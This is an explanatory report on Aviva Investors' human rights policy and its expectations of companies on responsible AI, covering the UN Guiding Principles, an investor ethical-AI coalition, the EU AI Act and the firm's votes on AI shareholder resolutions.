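# Aviva Investors' human rights policy and its published expectations on responsible AI

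## Aviva's human rights policy and the UN principles behind it

Aviva Investors is the asset management arm of Aviva plc, a British company that sells insurance, pensions and savings products. It invests for Aviva's own funds and for outside clients in company shares, corporate and government bonds, and real assets such as buildings and infrastructure. Insurance Journal (2022) put its assets under management at £262 billion in January 2022. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that scores large companies on their social and environmental record, put the figure for the whole Aviva group at about $479 billion in 2024.

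An asset manager usually owns a small part of each company in its portfolio. It cannot run those companies, but it can talk to their directors, vote at their general meetings and press governments to change the rules. Investors call this work stewardship. Engagement is dialogue in which an investor asks a company for a specific change. Aviva Investors uses both to influence its investee companies (those whose shares or bonds it holds for clients) on human rights and artificial intelligence (AI).

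### The documents and their standing

Aviva Investors' expectations of companies on human rights and responsible AI are spread across several documents. Aviva's *Resources and reporting hub* lists the policies in force across the group, and Aviva Investors' *Policies and documents* lists those of the asset manager. Staff have also written articles and reviews, some labelled "marketing communication", a regulatory term for promotional material.

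| Document | Publisher | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Policy | Aviva, for the whole group | Formal policy |
| Global Voting Policy | Aviva Investors | Formal policy on votes at company meetings |
| Baseline Exclusions Policy | Aviva and Aviva Investors | Formal policy on investments they refuse |
| Public Markets and Private Markets Sustainability Risk Policies | Aviva Investors | Formal policies on sustainability risk |
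| Articles, web pages and reviews | Aviva Investors and its staff | Commentary, in some cases labelled as marketing |
| Joint investor statements | Groups of investors | Shared position of the signatories |

Aviva's human rights policy is the most formal of these texts on the treatment of people, and a board-approved policy commits a firm to more than an analyst's article does. Aviva based the policy on a UN standard whose terms recur throughout the other documents.

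### The UN Guiding Principles

The Human Rights Council, the UN's main intergovernmental body on human rights, endorsed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (UNGPs) in June 2011, after six years of work led by John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist and UN special representative. Before the endorsement, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights said that the principles sought to provide "the first global standard" for preventing and addressing harm linked to business, a statement her office reprinted in its guide *The corporate responsibility to respect human rights*. The UNGPs are not a treaty and create no new legal obligations, but they gain force when a legislature writes parts of them into law or a company commits to them.

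The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) has three parts.

- **The state duty to protect.** Governments must protect people from abuse by third parties, businesses included, through laws, regulation and courts. In the commentary, which Shift, a non-profit that specialises in the UNGPs, publishes in an interactive edition, the recommendation to states is a "smart mix of measures", some mandatory and some voluntary.
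- **The corporate responsibility to respect.** Companies should avoid infringing people's rights and should deal with the harms they are involved in. This holds even where local law is weak or the government does not enforce it.
- **Access to remedy.** People whom a business has harmed need a way to have the harm put right, whether by apology, compensation, correction or a guarantee against repetition. The routes include courts, state bodies such as ombudsmen, and companies' own complaint channels.

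The responsibility to respect human rights requires a company to have a public policy commitment, human rights due diligence, and a process for remedy. This due diligence is continuous, unlike the one-off check a buyer makes before an acquisition. The company assesses the actual and possible effects of its business on people, consulting them where it can. It then acts on the findings, tracks whether the action worked, and reports publicly. If it cannot tackle everything at once, it starts with the most severe harms. Companies call these their salient human rights issues and rank them by harm to people rather than by financial cost to the business.

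A company's responsibility also depends on how it is involved in a harm. Suppose a bank uses software to sort loan applications, and the software turns people down because of their ethnic origin. The bank is an AI deployer, a company that uses an AI system in its business, and it causes the harm. The AI developer that built the software may contribute to the harm, for example by selling a product it knew to be biased. An investor that owns half a percent of the bank neither causes nor contributes to the harm, but under the UNGPs it is "directly linked" to it through its shareholding.

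The bank should stop the practice and provide remedy. A developer that contributed should end its own part, share in the remedy, and use any leverage it has to reduce the remaining harm. Leverage is the ability to change the behaviour of whoever is doing the harm. The investor's main duty is to use its leverage. It need not pay compensation itself, though it may help bring about a remedy. If it has too little leverage, it should seek more, for instance by joining other shareholders. If that fails, it should consider selling, taking into account whether that would make matters worse for the people affected.

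Financial institutions once disputed whether the UNGPs apply to minority shareholders. PRI (Principles for Responsible Investment), a UN-backed investor network, now treats the question as settled and holds that institutional investors have the same responsibility to respect human rights as any other business. The investors behind *Advance* (2022), a PRI stewardship initiative on human rights, describe their own responsibility in the same terms. An investor that controls a company, or that pressed it to adopt a harmful practice, may be contributing to the harm rather than only "directly linked" to it.

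For complaint channels outside the courts, which the UNGPs call grievance mechanisms, Principle 31 contains a list of tests. A mechanism should be:

- legitimate, so that the people it is meant for trust it;
- accessible, meaning known to those people and usable by them;
- predictable, with a clear procedure and timetable;
- equitable, giving complainants the information and advice they need to take part fairly;
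- transparent about the progress of complaints and the mechanism's overall performance;
- compatible with internationally recognised rights in its outcomes;
- a source of learning, so that complaints lead to fewer harms later.

A company that runs its own grievance mechanism should also base it on dialogue and consult its intended users about its design. Automated decisions make the accessibility test especially hard to meet. A rejected loan applicant may never learn that software made the decision, and so may not know there is anything to complain about.

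### What Aviva requires of itself

Aviva's group human rights policy (2023) commits the company to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (UNGPs). Its minimum standards are the International Bill of Human Rights (the Universal Declaration and the two UN covenants) and the core conventions of the International Labour Organization. The policy covers the whole group and, where appropriate, joint ventures and outsourcing arrangements. Where local law falls short of these standards or conflicts with them, Aviva undertakes to seek ways to honour them in principle, as far as possible. The policy also counts investments among Aviva's business relationships, so under its own policy the UNGPs apply to Aviva as a shareholder.

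Aviva's chief executive, Amanda Blanc, signs the human rights policy. A board committee on customers and sustainability reviews and approves it, and receives updates at least twice a year. The group company secretary leads the work. A working group on human rights and modern slavery, which includes Aviva Investors, meets at least twice a year. Every two years, Aviva assesses respect for human rights in all its markets.

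The policy gives less detail on salient issues. Aviva defines them as the UNGPs do, by how many people a harm affects, how grave it is and how far the victims can be restored to their earlier position. It promises to assess them as part of its due diligence. But the 2023 edition does not list them, so readers cannot tell which harms Aviva considers the most severe in its own business or its portfolio. In 2024, the World Benchmarking Alliance recommended that Aviva give examples of its conclusions and actions on salient issues.

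Most of the remaining duties concern people Aviva deals with directly. Staff are protected from discrimination and have the right to join a union. Customers should receive clear information and accessible products. Suppliers must sign a code of behaviour, and Aviva reserves the right to end a contract over modern slavery or other abuse. This gives it much more power over suppliers than over the companies it invests in, where it is usually one shareholder among thousands and has no contract to cancel.

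Aviva's own complaint channel is called Speak Up. Anyone affected by Aviva's activities can use it to report actual or suspected abuse, anonymously if they wish. The Speak Up team sorts the reports and passes them to the appropriate internal team to investigate. Aviva says it will not tolerate retaliation against anyone who raises a genuine concern. However, the policy describes the service mainly in terms of wrongdoing at work and has no separate procedure for people harmed by companies in which Aviva invests. Aviva's *Human rights and our modern slavery act statement* (2026) reports that the company investigated one human rights concern through Speak Up in 2025 and found that it did not meet the threshold for modern slavery.

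The remedy commitment follows the UNGPs closely. Aviva accepts that it must provide remedy where its activities cause or contribute to harm. Where it is only linked to a harm, as with most harms at investee companies, it does not promise remedy and instead relies on getting the company to act.

### What Aviva expects of investee companies

The investment chapter begins by recognising that Aviva's investments can harm people. It also states Aviva's belief that abuses can be financially material, meaning that they can damage a company's value or an investor's returns. These two reasons for concern often support the same action, but not always, because a severe harm to a few poor people may cost a large company almost nothing. The group policy gives more weight to the severity of harm, while *Powering change*, a page on Aviva Investors' stewardship, leans towards the financial reason. It describes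 the firm's task as intervening on matters that can materially affect the long-term value of clients' investments, and includes human rights abuses among them.

Aviva's investment process starts with screening. Aviva excludes companies that earn more than a set share of their revenue from certain activities, such as making controversial weapons. It may also exclude a company that, in its judgement, breaches the principles of the UN Global Compact, a UN corporate responsibility initiative, and has not taken the necessary remedial steps. Aviva admits that the data available for this second screen are limited.

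Analysts at Aviva Investors study the human rights practices of companies that pass the screen, using information from data vendors, company reports, unions, journalists and campaign groups. How much the findings influence a decision to buy or sell depends on the fund's strategy. The process for real assets is more structured. Staff assess whether the borrower or counterparty to each proposed deal respects the UNGPs, and refer high-risk cases to specialists.

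The expectations themselves appear under the heading of active ownership. In general, Aviva Investors asks companies to:

- publish a human rights commitment or policy;
- carry out continuing human rights due diligence;
- have a grievance mechanism that gives access to remedy and meets the UNGP effectiveness criteria.

These requests match the main parts of the corporate responsibility to respect human rights almost item for item, so Aviva Investors is asking companies to follow the UN standard and adds little of its own. It chooses which companies to approach based on salient issues, exposure to high-risk sectors or countries, allegations of serious abuse, the size and type of its holding, and its chance of having any influence. It could therefore give lower priority to a severe harm at a company in which it holds very little.

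If a company does not respond, Aviva Investors can vote against the re-election of senior directors or support a shareholder resolution. It sells only as a last resort because it considers influence more effective. Before excluding a company on human rights grounds, it weighs the severity of the harm, the company's efforts to repair it and any damage that Aviva's withdrawal might do. This approach applies the UN Guiding Principles' reasoning on leverage to an investment portfolio.

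The wording leaves Aviva plenty of discretion. For example, after the campaign group Just Finance International reported alleged abuses around the Kingfisher oil project in Uganda, Aviva (2025) replied that its exposure to individual companies varies over time with investment strategy, and that it may consider engagement when problems arise at companies it invests in.

The chapter ends with Aviva's work on public policy, which it calls macro stewardship. Aviva treats some human rights abuses as market failures that no investor can correct alone, and it asks governments for mandatory reporting and mandatory human rights and environmental due diligence. In January 2022 Aviva Investors called on the finance ministers of 35 countries to support national action plans on business and human rights.

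### AI and privacy in the policy text

The 2023 policy does not mention artificial intelligence, algorithms or digital rights. It covers privacy only for Aviva's own staff and customers. In the chapter on customers, Aviva commits to being clear about how it uses personal data and says it adds checks to its processes to promote fairness, impartial treatment and non-discrimination. An insurer that prices policies by algorithm would need such checks, but the passage mentions no technology and does not cover investee companies.

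AI still falls within the policy's general terms. The International Bill of Human Rights covers privacy, freedom of expression and freedom from discrimination, and due diligence under the UNGPs applies to any product or process that may harm people. A company that checked whether its factories were safe but not whether its facial recognition software misidentified people would fall short of what Aviva Investors requests. This is an inference from the UN standard, and Aviva does not state it in the policy. Aviva's four specific requests on AI, which cover governance, transparency, impact assessment and grievance mechanisms, come from other documents.

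### How the policy developed

Aviva's work on corporate human rights predates the policy. According to Aviva Investors' *Protecting human rights through the power of benchmarks*, the firm created the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark in 2013 to make companies compete on their human rights record, though elsewhere Aviva describes itself as one of the founding partners. The benchmark ranked companies in agriculture, clothing, and extractive industries such as mining on their policies, practices and performance. Aviva Investors used the 2018 results to choose companies to engage with in 2019.

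In the February 2021 edition of the policy, Aviva (2021) already endorsed the UNGPs and expressly relied on the benchmark in its investment work. The investment section was much shorter. It did not mention AI or include the requests for a policy, due diligence and a grievance mechanism, and the only exclusion it described was for controversial weapons. In January 2022, Aviva Investors added human rights and biodiversity to its expectations of company boards, as Insurance Journal reported. The 2023 edition added the specific requests, the criteria for selling and a separate commitment on remedy.

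In its modern slavery statement for 2023, Aviva (2023) wrote that it had reviewed its human rights policy with an outside expert and planned a further review for 2024. On its human rights page in 2026, Aviva says that it "maintained and strengthened" key policies during 2025, including the human rights policy, but does not say what changed. It also says the policy identifies the key rights-holders and issues for the business. The 2023 edition has no such list, which suggests that Aviva has since rewritten at least part of the text. A later edition may therefore mention AI, although the 2021 and 2023 editions do not.

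### How UN bodies apply the principles to AI

While Aviva was revising its policy, UN bodies were working out what the UNGPs require when an AI system causes harm. The most detailed guidance for ordinary companies is *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights. The Working Group, a panel of independent experts, drew on more than 75 written submissions as well as interviews and consultations. It looked at states and businesses that buy and use AI without developing it, as most of the banks, retailers and manufacturers in a typical portfolio do.

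Its central point is that a business must respect human rights across the life cycle of an AI system, even if a third party developed it. People harmed by the system should have access to effective remedy. The Working Group found that many businesses were still at an early stage in understanding how their use of AI affects human rights, and that existing routes to remedy were falling behind. Because businesses remain responsible for third-party systems, an investor has good grounds to ask an AI deployer about due diligence on its suppliers' software.

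The Working Group also counted more than 1,000 AI-related standards worldwide and over 50 governance initiatives based on ethics, responsibility or safety. It saw a shift from voluntary guidelines to binding law, but with gaps. The European Union's AI Act bans certain systems inside the EU but allows companies to export them. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on AI, lets each country decide how far its measures apply to private companies that are not acting for public authorities. Investor pressure matters more where the law has such gaps.

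The UN human rights office published a report on states' own duties in June 2026. According to CADE's summary, *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, states should use systematic due diligence to prevent, assess and remedy AI risks, especially in high-risk public and military uses.

On 6 October 2026 the Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*, the law professor Yuval Shany calls it the Council's first detailed resolution devoted solely to AI. The preamble refers to the UNGPs and calls for human rights due diligence and impact assessment, to help states and businesses find and address the harms of AI systems. It also covers transparency, explainability, meaningful human oversight and access to effective remedies. Council resolutions do not bind companies. Shany welcomes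 this one but thinks it falls short in several ways.

In *HRC63* (2026), a statement published by the International Service for Human Rights, civil society organisations welcomed the text's attention to economic and social rights and the environment, but regretted that it did not deal sufficiently with AI-enabled surveillance or the rights to assembly and association. They also wanted stronger language on how AI amplifies harm to historically marginalised groups.

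## What Aviva Investors asks companies to do about AI

Aviva Investors repeatedly makes four requests of companies, both in its own writing about AI and in texts it has supported with other investors. It asks them to make their boards and senior managers responsible for AI, tell the public how they govern it, assess its effects on people's rights, and offer a grievance mechanism and remedy to anyone they harm.

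Aviva Investors has made some of these requests in its own name. The fullest set comes from the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, a group of investors and civil society organisations convened by the World Benchmarking Alliance, whose December 2025 membership list includes Aviva Investors. In the World Benchmarking Alliance's *2024 Investor statement on Ethical AI* (2024), the coalition's investors asked technology companies for ethical principles, strong governance, evidence that the principles work in practice, and impact assessments. Grievance mechanisms are not on that list but appear in a case study of the coalition's work that PRI published in 2025, when the coalition won PRI's human rights award.

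| Request | UNGP step | Source of the AI request |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Policy commitment; acting on due diligence findings | Aviva Investors' articles, staff and joint statement |
| Transparency | Policy commitment; public reporting | Mainly the joint statement |
| Impact assessment | Assessing harm as part of due diligence | Joint statement and joint letter to EU lawmakers |
| Grievance mechanisms and remedy | Remedy | Coalition case study only |

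On governance, the coalition wants board-level responsibility and training, with clear lines of accountability to senior executives. Its checklist, printed in the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), also describes an oversight body of internal and external experts that can veto or change AI products. Investors used the checklist as a flexible guide to their conversations with companies, so a company does not pass or fail on each item.

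To be transparent about AI, Aviva Investors says, a company should first publish an AI policy tailored to its business. The policy should cover accountability, human intervention and explainability (whether people can understand how a system reached its result). The company should then explain how it applies the policy to particular products, which would differ between a chip maker and a social network, for example.

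Companies should assess impacts regularly, involving the people affected and, where needed, outside experts. They should publish a summary of the scope and recommendations and link them to action. The World Benchmarking Alliance cites an assessment that Microsoft commissioned from the law firm Foley Hoag after shareholders raised concerns about its sales to government agencies. The published version explains its method and gives detailed findings.

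The request on grievance mechanisms has the least support. According to the case study, companies should provide access to remedy for users "and anyone impacted by technology use", which includes people who never chose to use the product. But the case study is the coalition's description of its own work, and investors did not sign it. Aviva's human rights policy asks for grievance mechanisms only in general terms.

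### Articles and interviews since 2021

Aviva Investors first mentioned AI as a small part of a wider criticism of technology companies. In *Investors should confront the dark side of tech* (2021), Louise Piffaut and Charles Devereux, both environmental, social and governance (ESG) analysts at Aviva Investors, warned funds that select companies on ESG grounds against treating technology as a safe choice. They pointed to the energy use of data centres, tax avoidance, a lack of diversity and the voting power of founders, and said AI and facial recognition raised difficult questions about data privacy. They called for good governance, including independent boards that could hold executives to account. They wanted investors to engage with technology companies rather than shun them, but made no detailed request on AI.

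In March 2022, Aviva Investors published an article on human rights that contrasted technology with mining. Companies such as Facebook and Twitter mainly affect their customers, through how they manage content and protect free speech. Their direct employees tend to be skilled and well paid. A mining company's largest effects are on local communities and on a large, often low-paid workforce. An investor applying the same UN standard should therefore ask the two industries different questions. The comparison leaves out people who are neither customers nor staff, such as a passer-by whom facial recognition misidentifies.

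The same article describes the clearest case of Aviva Investors pressing a company on AI in its own name. The firm had asked Alphabet, Google's parent company, to do more to identify and manage human rights risks, including discrimination embedded in AI. Alphabet made improvements, but investors thought them too slow given how serious the risks were. Aviva Investors then co-filed a shareholder resolution at the 2020 annual meeting, calling for a human rights risk committee of independent directors. Alphabet's founders, who hold a majority of the votes, defeated it, although 45% of independent shareholders voted in favour. In October 2020 Alphabet gave its existing audit committee oversight of civil and human rights risks, which was less than the investors had asked for.

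By 2023 Piffaut was head of ESG equity integration. In an interview for ESG Investor's *Striving to Keep Pace in AI Race*, she said "safeguards are scarce" and the companies building AI systems rarely answer for their effects on people. She supported the risk-based approach of the EU's draft AI Act, which would ban the worst uses and set different rules and transparency levels for others. She also said investors should start thinking about a "just transition" for workers, a term from climate policy that means protecting people whose jobs disappear as the economy changes.

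*Tech companies must tackle the destructive risks of AI* (2023), an article on the cryptocurrency news site CryptoPolitan, reports a firmer request. It says Aviva Investors was pressing consumer, media and industrial companies to retrain workers whose jobs were at risk from AI instead of dismissing them. The article does not quote the firm directly on this point, so it is weaker evidence than Piffaut's interview.

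In more recent articles, Aviva Investors treats AI mainly as a question of corporate governance. In March 2025, it predicted more shareholder resolutions on AI, whose risks it described as less understood (Aviva Investors, 2025). It promised to judge proposals by their contribution to long-term value and to prioritise governance, transparency and accountability. In August 2026, it reported more resolutions to improve AI governance and said that it had "widely supported" them (Aviva Investors, 2026). Both articles are labelled "marketing communication", and Aviva Investors does not ask for human rights impact assessments or remedy in either.

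The 2026 article also reports that Aviva Investors' support for shareholder resolutions on governance rose from 33.1% in the first half of 2025 to 45.6% in the first half of 2026, while its support for those on social issues fell from 36.3% to 24.6%. It gives no separate figures for AI. If votes on AI resolutions follow the same pattern, Aviva Investors is more likely to support a proposal about board oversight of AI than one about harm to people.

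### The letter on the EU AI Act

Aviva Investors has also sought legal duties for companies. In the firm's *By The People, For The People* (2021), Marte Borhaug, then its global head of sustainable outcomes, said that "human rights can't be voluntary". Her colleague Thomas Tayler argued that a company that does human rights work properly bears a cost that a less careful competitor may avoid.

In February 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, 149 members of the Investor Alliance for Human Rights, a network for responsible investors, called for stronger human rights protections in it. ESG Investor named Aviva Investors among the signatories. The investors wanted the Act to require human rights impact assessments from companies that develop or deploy AI, and to make AI providers enter information in a public database. ESG Investor's *Investors Call for EU AI Act to Reinforce Trust*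 reported that they also objected to discriminatory "predictive policing" and warned of the risks of military AI.

The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 partly met both main requests. It requires public bodies and private providers of public services to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they deploy most kinds of high-risk AI. The same duty applies to companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, which Aviva itself sells. Most private employers that screen job applicants with AI do not have to carry out the assessment. Neither do AI developers, though they must manage risks to fundamental rights.

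The Act also creates a public EU database in which developers must register most high-risk systems. Public authorities, but not private deployers, must also register their use of these systems. Entries on policing, migration and border control are hidden from the public. The Act bans predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. Many civil society groups had pressed for similar provisions, so it is hard to tell how much the investors' letter contributed.

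Much of this is not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, companies must obey data protection and equality law, but investors who want a human rights impact assessment from them will have to keep asking for one.

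### The ethical AI coalition and its results

The coalition began in September 2022 with 32 investors and the sole aim of getting technology companies to publish AI principles. By November 2025 it had 64 investors, who together managed $11.3 trillion, and 14 civil society groups. CryptoPolitan named Aviva Investors as a member in 2023, and the World Benchmarking Alliance confirmed this in its December 2025 list, which marks one other investor as a former member. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Latest insights* page has since listed a 2026 investor statement, so the coalition may have updated its 2024 requests.

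In its first phase the coalition approached 44 companies that had no public AI principles, and 19 of them published some. A few told investors privately that the pressure had prompted or hastened the decision. The World Benchmarking Alliance calls the overall link between the coalition's pressure and the new principles a correlation. The coalition had no comparison group, and ChatGPT and new regulation were also pushing companies to publish principles.

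By late 2025, 52 of the 76 companies the investor coalition had contacted since 2022 had responded, and 31 had met investors online. The 68% response rate overstates engagement, because a company counts as responsive if it merely acknowledges the approach. Alphabet and Amazon are counted as responsive, but among the largest US cloud companies only Microsoft gave more than a cursory reply. Nvidia did not respond. Despite having trillions of dollars under management, the coalition struggled to reach some of the companies that mattered to Aviva Investors, whose holdings in 2023 included Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to CryptoPolitan.

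Some companies disputed that the requests applied to them. One semiconductor company argued that its job was to make chips efficient and reliable for the businesses that develop AI. Nvidia and Qualcomm, in the same industry, have published detailed AI policies, which weakens that argument.

Disclosure has also slowed. In early 2026, the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* gave results for 200 large technology companies:

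- 77 had public AI principles, of which nine had published them for the first time in 2025, compared with 19 the year before;
- 41 included respect for human rights in their principles;
- 24 explained how they govern AI internally;
- none showed that it had carried out comprehensive human rights impact assessments of its AI systems.

### Illustration: a hiring filter

In this invented example, a listed company sells software that employers use to filter job applications. The filter passes 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A (30%) and 200 of 1,000 from group B (20%).

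Group B's pass rate is two-thirds of group A's. Under a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's is a sign of possible discrimination. Group B would need a pass rate of 24% to reach that threshold, and even then 60 fewer applicants would pass from group B than from group A.

The company has to investigate the cause of the gap, because the gap does not prove that the filter is unfair. If 300 people in each group could do the job, the filter has rejected at least 100 capable applicants from group B. But if the job requires a licence that fewer people in group B hold, the cause may lie outside the software.

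For governance, the company would make a named executive responsible for the filter's effects on applicants and give a committee the power to change or withdraw it. The board would oversee both. Directors could still miss the problem if managers report only the overall pass rate of 25%, which is unremarkable.

**Transparency.** The company would publish its AI principles and explain how it applies them to the filter, for instance by comparing pass rates between groups. It could do this without publishing the pass rates, in which case a reader would learn that the company tests for bias but not what it found.

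**Impact assessment.** The company would measure the gap, look for its cause and consult applicants and outside experts. If it found that the software marks people down for career breaks, it would correct the filter and publish a summary. However, an assessment that compared only men with women could miss a gap between ethnic groups, and a single test before sale could go out of date if an employer later set a stricter pass mark. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *AI governance at a crossroads* (2026) likewise argues that one-off assessments are not enough for systems that change quickly.

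**Grievance mechanisms and remedy.** Rejected applicants are not the developer's customers and may never have heard of it. The developer would need to work with employers to tell applicants that software had screened them and how to challenge the result. Remedy could include a review by a person, a reopened application or compensation. But complaints may never reveal the difference between the groups, because each applicant sees only their own rejection. If 1% of the 800 rejected applicants in group B complained, the eight complaints might be spread over several employers, and none would show that group A had done better.

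### Procedure and outcomes

The main objection to the requests is that they concern whether a company has certain procedures and set no limit on the harm its products may do. The hiring company could set up a committee, publish principles and open a complaints channel without narrowing the gap. The 2026 results support the objection, since 77 companies had published principles and none had shown a comprehensive impact assessment. The World Benchmarking Alliance concedes that principles are widely seen as a "safe" disclosure. Vaidehee Sachdev, who led Aviva Investors' research on social issues, made a related point in the Aviva Investors article of March 2022. She said investors cannot judge a company's human rights performance accurately from corporate reporting and talks with executives alone, and should also consult sources such as trade unions.

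Disclosure is still a good place to start. In the World Benchmarking Alliance's 2022 *Investor Statement on Ethical AI*, investors asked companies to commit publicly to AI principles "as a first step". Only 20 of the 150 companies assessed at that time had done so. Shareholders, staff and campaigners can hold a company to a published commitment and use it to compare the company with its competitors. Investors can also ask both a telecoms operator and a software company for such a commitment, whereas no single measure of harm would suit both.

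Outcome measures also have problems. The hiring company could equalise its pass rates by letting through 100 more applicants from group B at random, which would improve the figures without making the filter better at recognising capable people. An investor would also need disclosure about procedure to know how the company had closed the gap.

Earlier human rights work suggests that public pressure has a limited effect. In March 2020, more than 170 investors, including Aviva Investors, published a statement aimed at 95 companies that had scored zero on due diligence in the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark. By November, 16 of the 95 had improved their scores.

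The case for disclosure as a first step was stronger in 2022, when few companies had published anything, than it is now. The coalition's investors have begun asking social media and other platform companies for case studies and figures that show whether their policies work. For the hiring company, useful figures would include pass rates by group, the number of complaints upheld and the time taken to correct a fault. An investor could ask for all of these under the existing requests on transparency, impact assessment and remedy.

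## How voting and engagement back the expectations

Directors need shareholders' votes to keep their seats, so votes are harder for a company to ignore than letters. In *Voting rights strategy*, Aviva Investors calls voting the "ultimate sanction" for holding managers to account. The firm typically votes at more than 6,000 shareholder meetings a year and publishes its votes.

Aviva Investors has had a formal voting policy since 1994 and has taken corporate responsibility into account since 2001, according to its *Voting with conviction*. In 2019 it changed the policy to vote against the boards of companies that score poorly in the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark.

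Aviva Investors' current voting policy is the 23-page Global Voting Policy. Aviva Investors (2026) cited the policy's positions on executive pay and online-only meetings in its review of the annual general meeting (AGM) season. It discussed its AI votes in the same article but cited no rule on AI. The firm explains those votes publicly in its articles and in the reasons it gives for individual decisions.

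### From concern to vote

Aviva Investors' *Striking a balance* (2024) sets out when the firm may vote against a director on human rights grounds. The firm expects a company to have a robust process for finding and managing human rights risks in its value chain. It assesses companies against the UNGPs and the International Labour Organization's core conventions, and uses scores from the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark and the World Benchmarking Alliance. If a company falls short, the firm usually votes against the board chair.

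In the first half of 2024, Aviva Investors did not support management at 66 companies because of concerns about people, excluding board diversity. This was down from 88 a year earlier. With board diversity included, the 2024 total was 891, so human rights accounted for a small part of these votes.

One of the companies was the US retailer Costco, which had scored zero on the benchmark's due diligence indicators for five years and has a long, opaque food supply chain. Aviva Investors approached Costco in 2024 after the company had improved some of its disclosures. Costco was receptive at first but said it could not give details of how it was dealing with child labour on farms and forced labour on fishing vessels. Aviva Investors voted against the chair and then kept talking to the company.

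A low score does not lead automatically to a vote against the chair, because the firm considers each company's circumstances. Aviva Investors' *The power of governance* (2025) shows how far this can go. Campaigners had filed resolutions at three British retailers asking for more transparency about how they set pay, and Aviva Investors voted differently on each:

- **Marks & Spencer: against.** The company already paid its direct employees the Real Living Wage, a voluntary UK pay standard, and the firm preferred to continue the dialogue.
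- **JD Sports: for.** The company did not pay the Real Living Wage and disclosed little about its pay practices.
- **Next: abstain.** The company did not pay the Real Living Wage either, but the firm found it receptive.

Next and JD Sports had the same shortcoming, so the quality of the dialogue affected the vote. This rewards companies that listen, but it also lets a company avoid an adverse vote by promising to improve. Outsiders did not attend the meetings, so they cannot easily tell whether such a promise deserved the benefit of the doubt.

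Selling its shares in a company is the last step Aviva Investors takes. It has openly threatened to do so in its climate work, and BusinessGreen's *Aviva Investors threatens to divest from firms that fail climate tests* reported that it had written to 30 high-carbon companies. At the end of November 2026, the firm's web page on sustainable investing mentioned a climate stewardship programme but no equivalent for AI.

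Aviva keeps considerable discretion earlier in the process. In its reply on the Kingfisher oil project, it said that it may consider engagement, which does not commit it to contacting a company or to a deadline after which it would vote or sell.

### Measuring engagement

In 2019 Aviva Investors, APG and Nordea wrote to all 101 companies in the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark. They praised good scores, flagged poor ones and offered to talk. The three investors engaged with nearly 50 companies between them. Aviva Investors approached 13 directly and received 10 responses.

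Aviva Investors now publishes annual totals in its sustainability review. It counts meetings, letters, group meetings and consultation responses as "substantive" engagements if they are targeted and tailored. A positive outcome is a change in a company's behaviour that matches something the firm had asked for, whether or not there is evidence that the request caused the change. On the web page for the review's 2025 edition, the firm names energy security, climate change, demographics and critical minerals as themes that will shape economies, but does not mention AI.

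Much of the investor pressure on technology companies over AI is collective. Aviva Investors belongs to an ethical AI coalition. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a brief by the US shareholder advocacy group Majority Action, lists the coalition's leaders as Amundi, Fidelity International, Boston Common Asset Management and Candriam. If a company publishes AI principles after the coalition writes to it, several investors could each report this as a positive outcome.

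### Votes on AI resolutions

*Investor Views on AI Oversight* (Stewart and Meng, 2025), a study for the research firm Morningstar, provides the best evidence on individual votes. Stewart and Meng examined 15 shareholder resolutions on AI at US companies between December 2023 and February 2025, and printed Aviva Investors' reasons for eight of its votes. Aviva Investors supported the resolution in six of those eight votes.

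| Meeting | Request | Aviva Investors' vote | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on AI misinformation | For | 21% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | For | 7% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | For | 18% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Human rights impact assessment of AI-driven advertising | For | 19% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on the risks of supplying AI for oil and gas production | Against | 10% |
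| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | For | 19% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on data used to train AI | Against | 36% |
| Apple, February 2025 | Report on data used to train AI | For | 12% |

The totals for Alphabet understate the support from ordinary investors, because the founders control most of the votes. Stewart and Meng also calculated "adjusted" support, which excludes founders, executives, board members and strategic investors. The impact assessment won 48% on that measure, the misinformation report 46% and the change to the audit committee 19%. At Meta, which also has a controlling founder, a similar misinformation proposal won 54% of independent votes but still failed. Voting alone therefore gives Aviva Investors little power over some of the largest AI developers.

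Aviva Investors' reasons for its votes are mostly financial. At Alphabet, it wanted the misinformation report to give shareholders more insight into "potential financial risks", though the proposal also asked about risks to public welfare. At Microsoft in 2024, Aviva Investors pointed to gaps in the company's reporting, especially on whether its measures against misinformation worked. Legal & General, a British insurer and asset manager, opposed the same proposal because it considered Microsoft a leader in disclosure.

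Aviva Investors supported the Alphabet committee change because it clarified which directors were accountable without creating a new structure. Stewart and Meng give the same reason for its support of the impact assessment, where it makes little sense. They also repeat Aberdeen's and Legal & General's reasons there, so the most likely explanation is an editing error. The study therefore shows that Aviva Investors backed the assessment but does not establish why.

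The two votes on training data are harder to reconcile. Microsoft and Apple faced nearly identical requests less than three months apart. Aviva Investors opposed the one at Microsoft because it thought the company's practices were sufficient. It supported the one at Apple, citing a lawsuit over eavesdropping by the Siri voice assistant and Apple's partnership with OpenAI, which faced copyright claims. Yet Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and used its models widely. Aberdeen voted for the Microsoft proposal, arguing that the company had promised to prevent copyright infringement but had not set out a detailed strategy.

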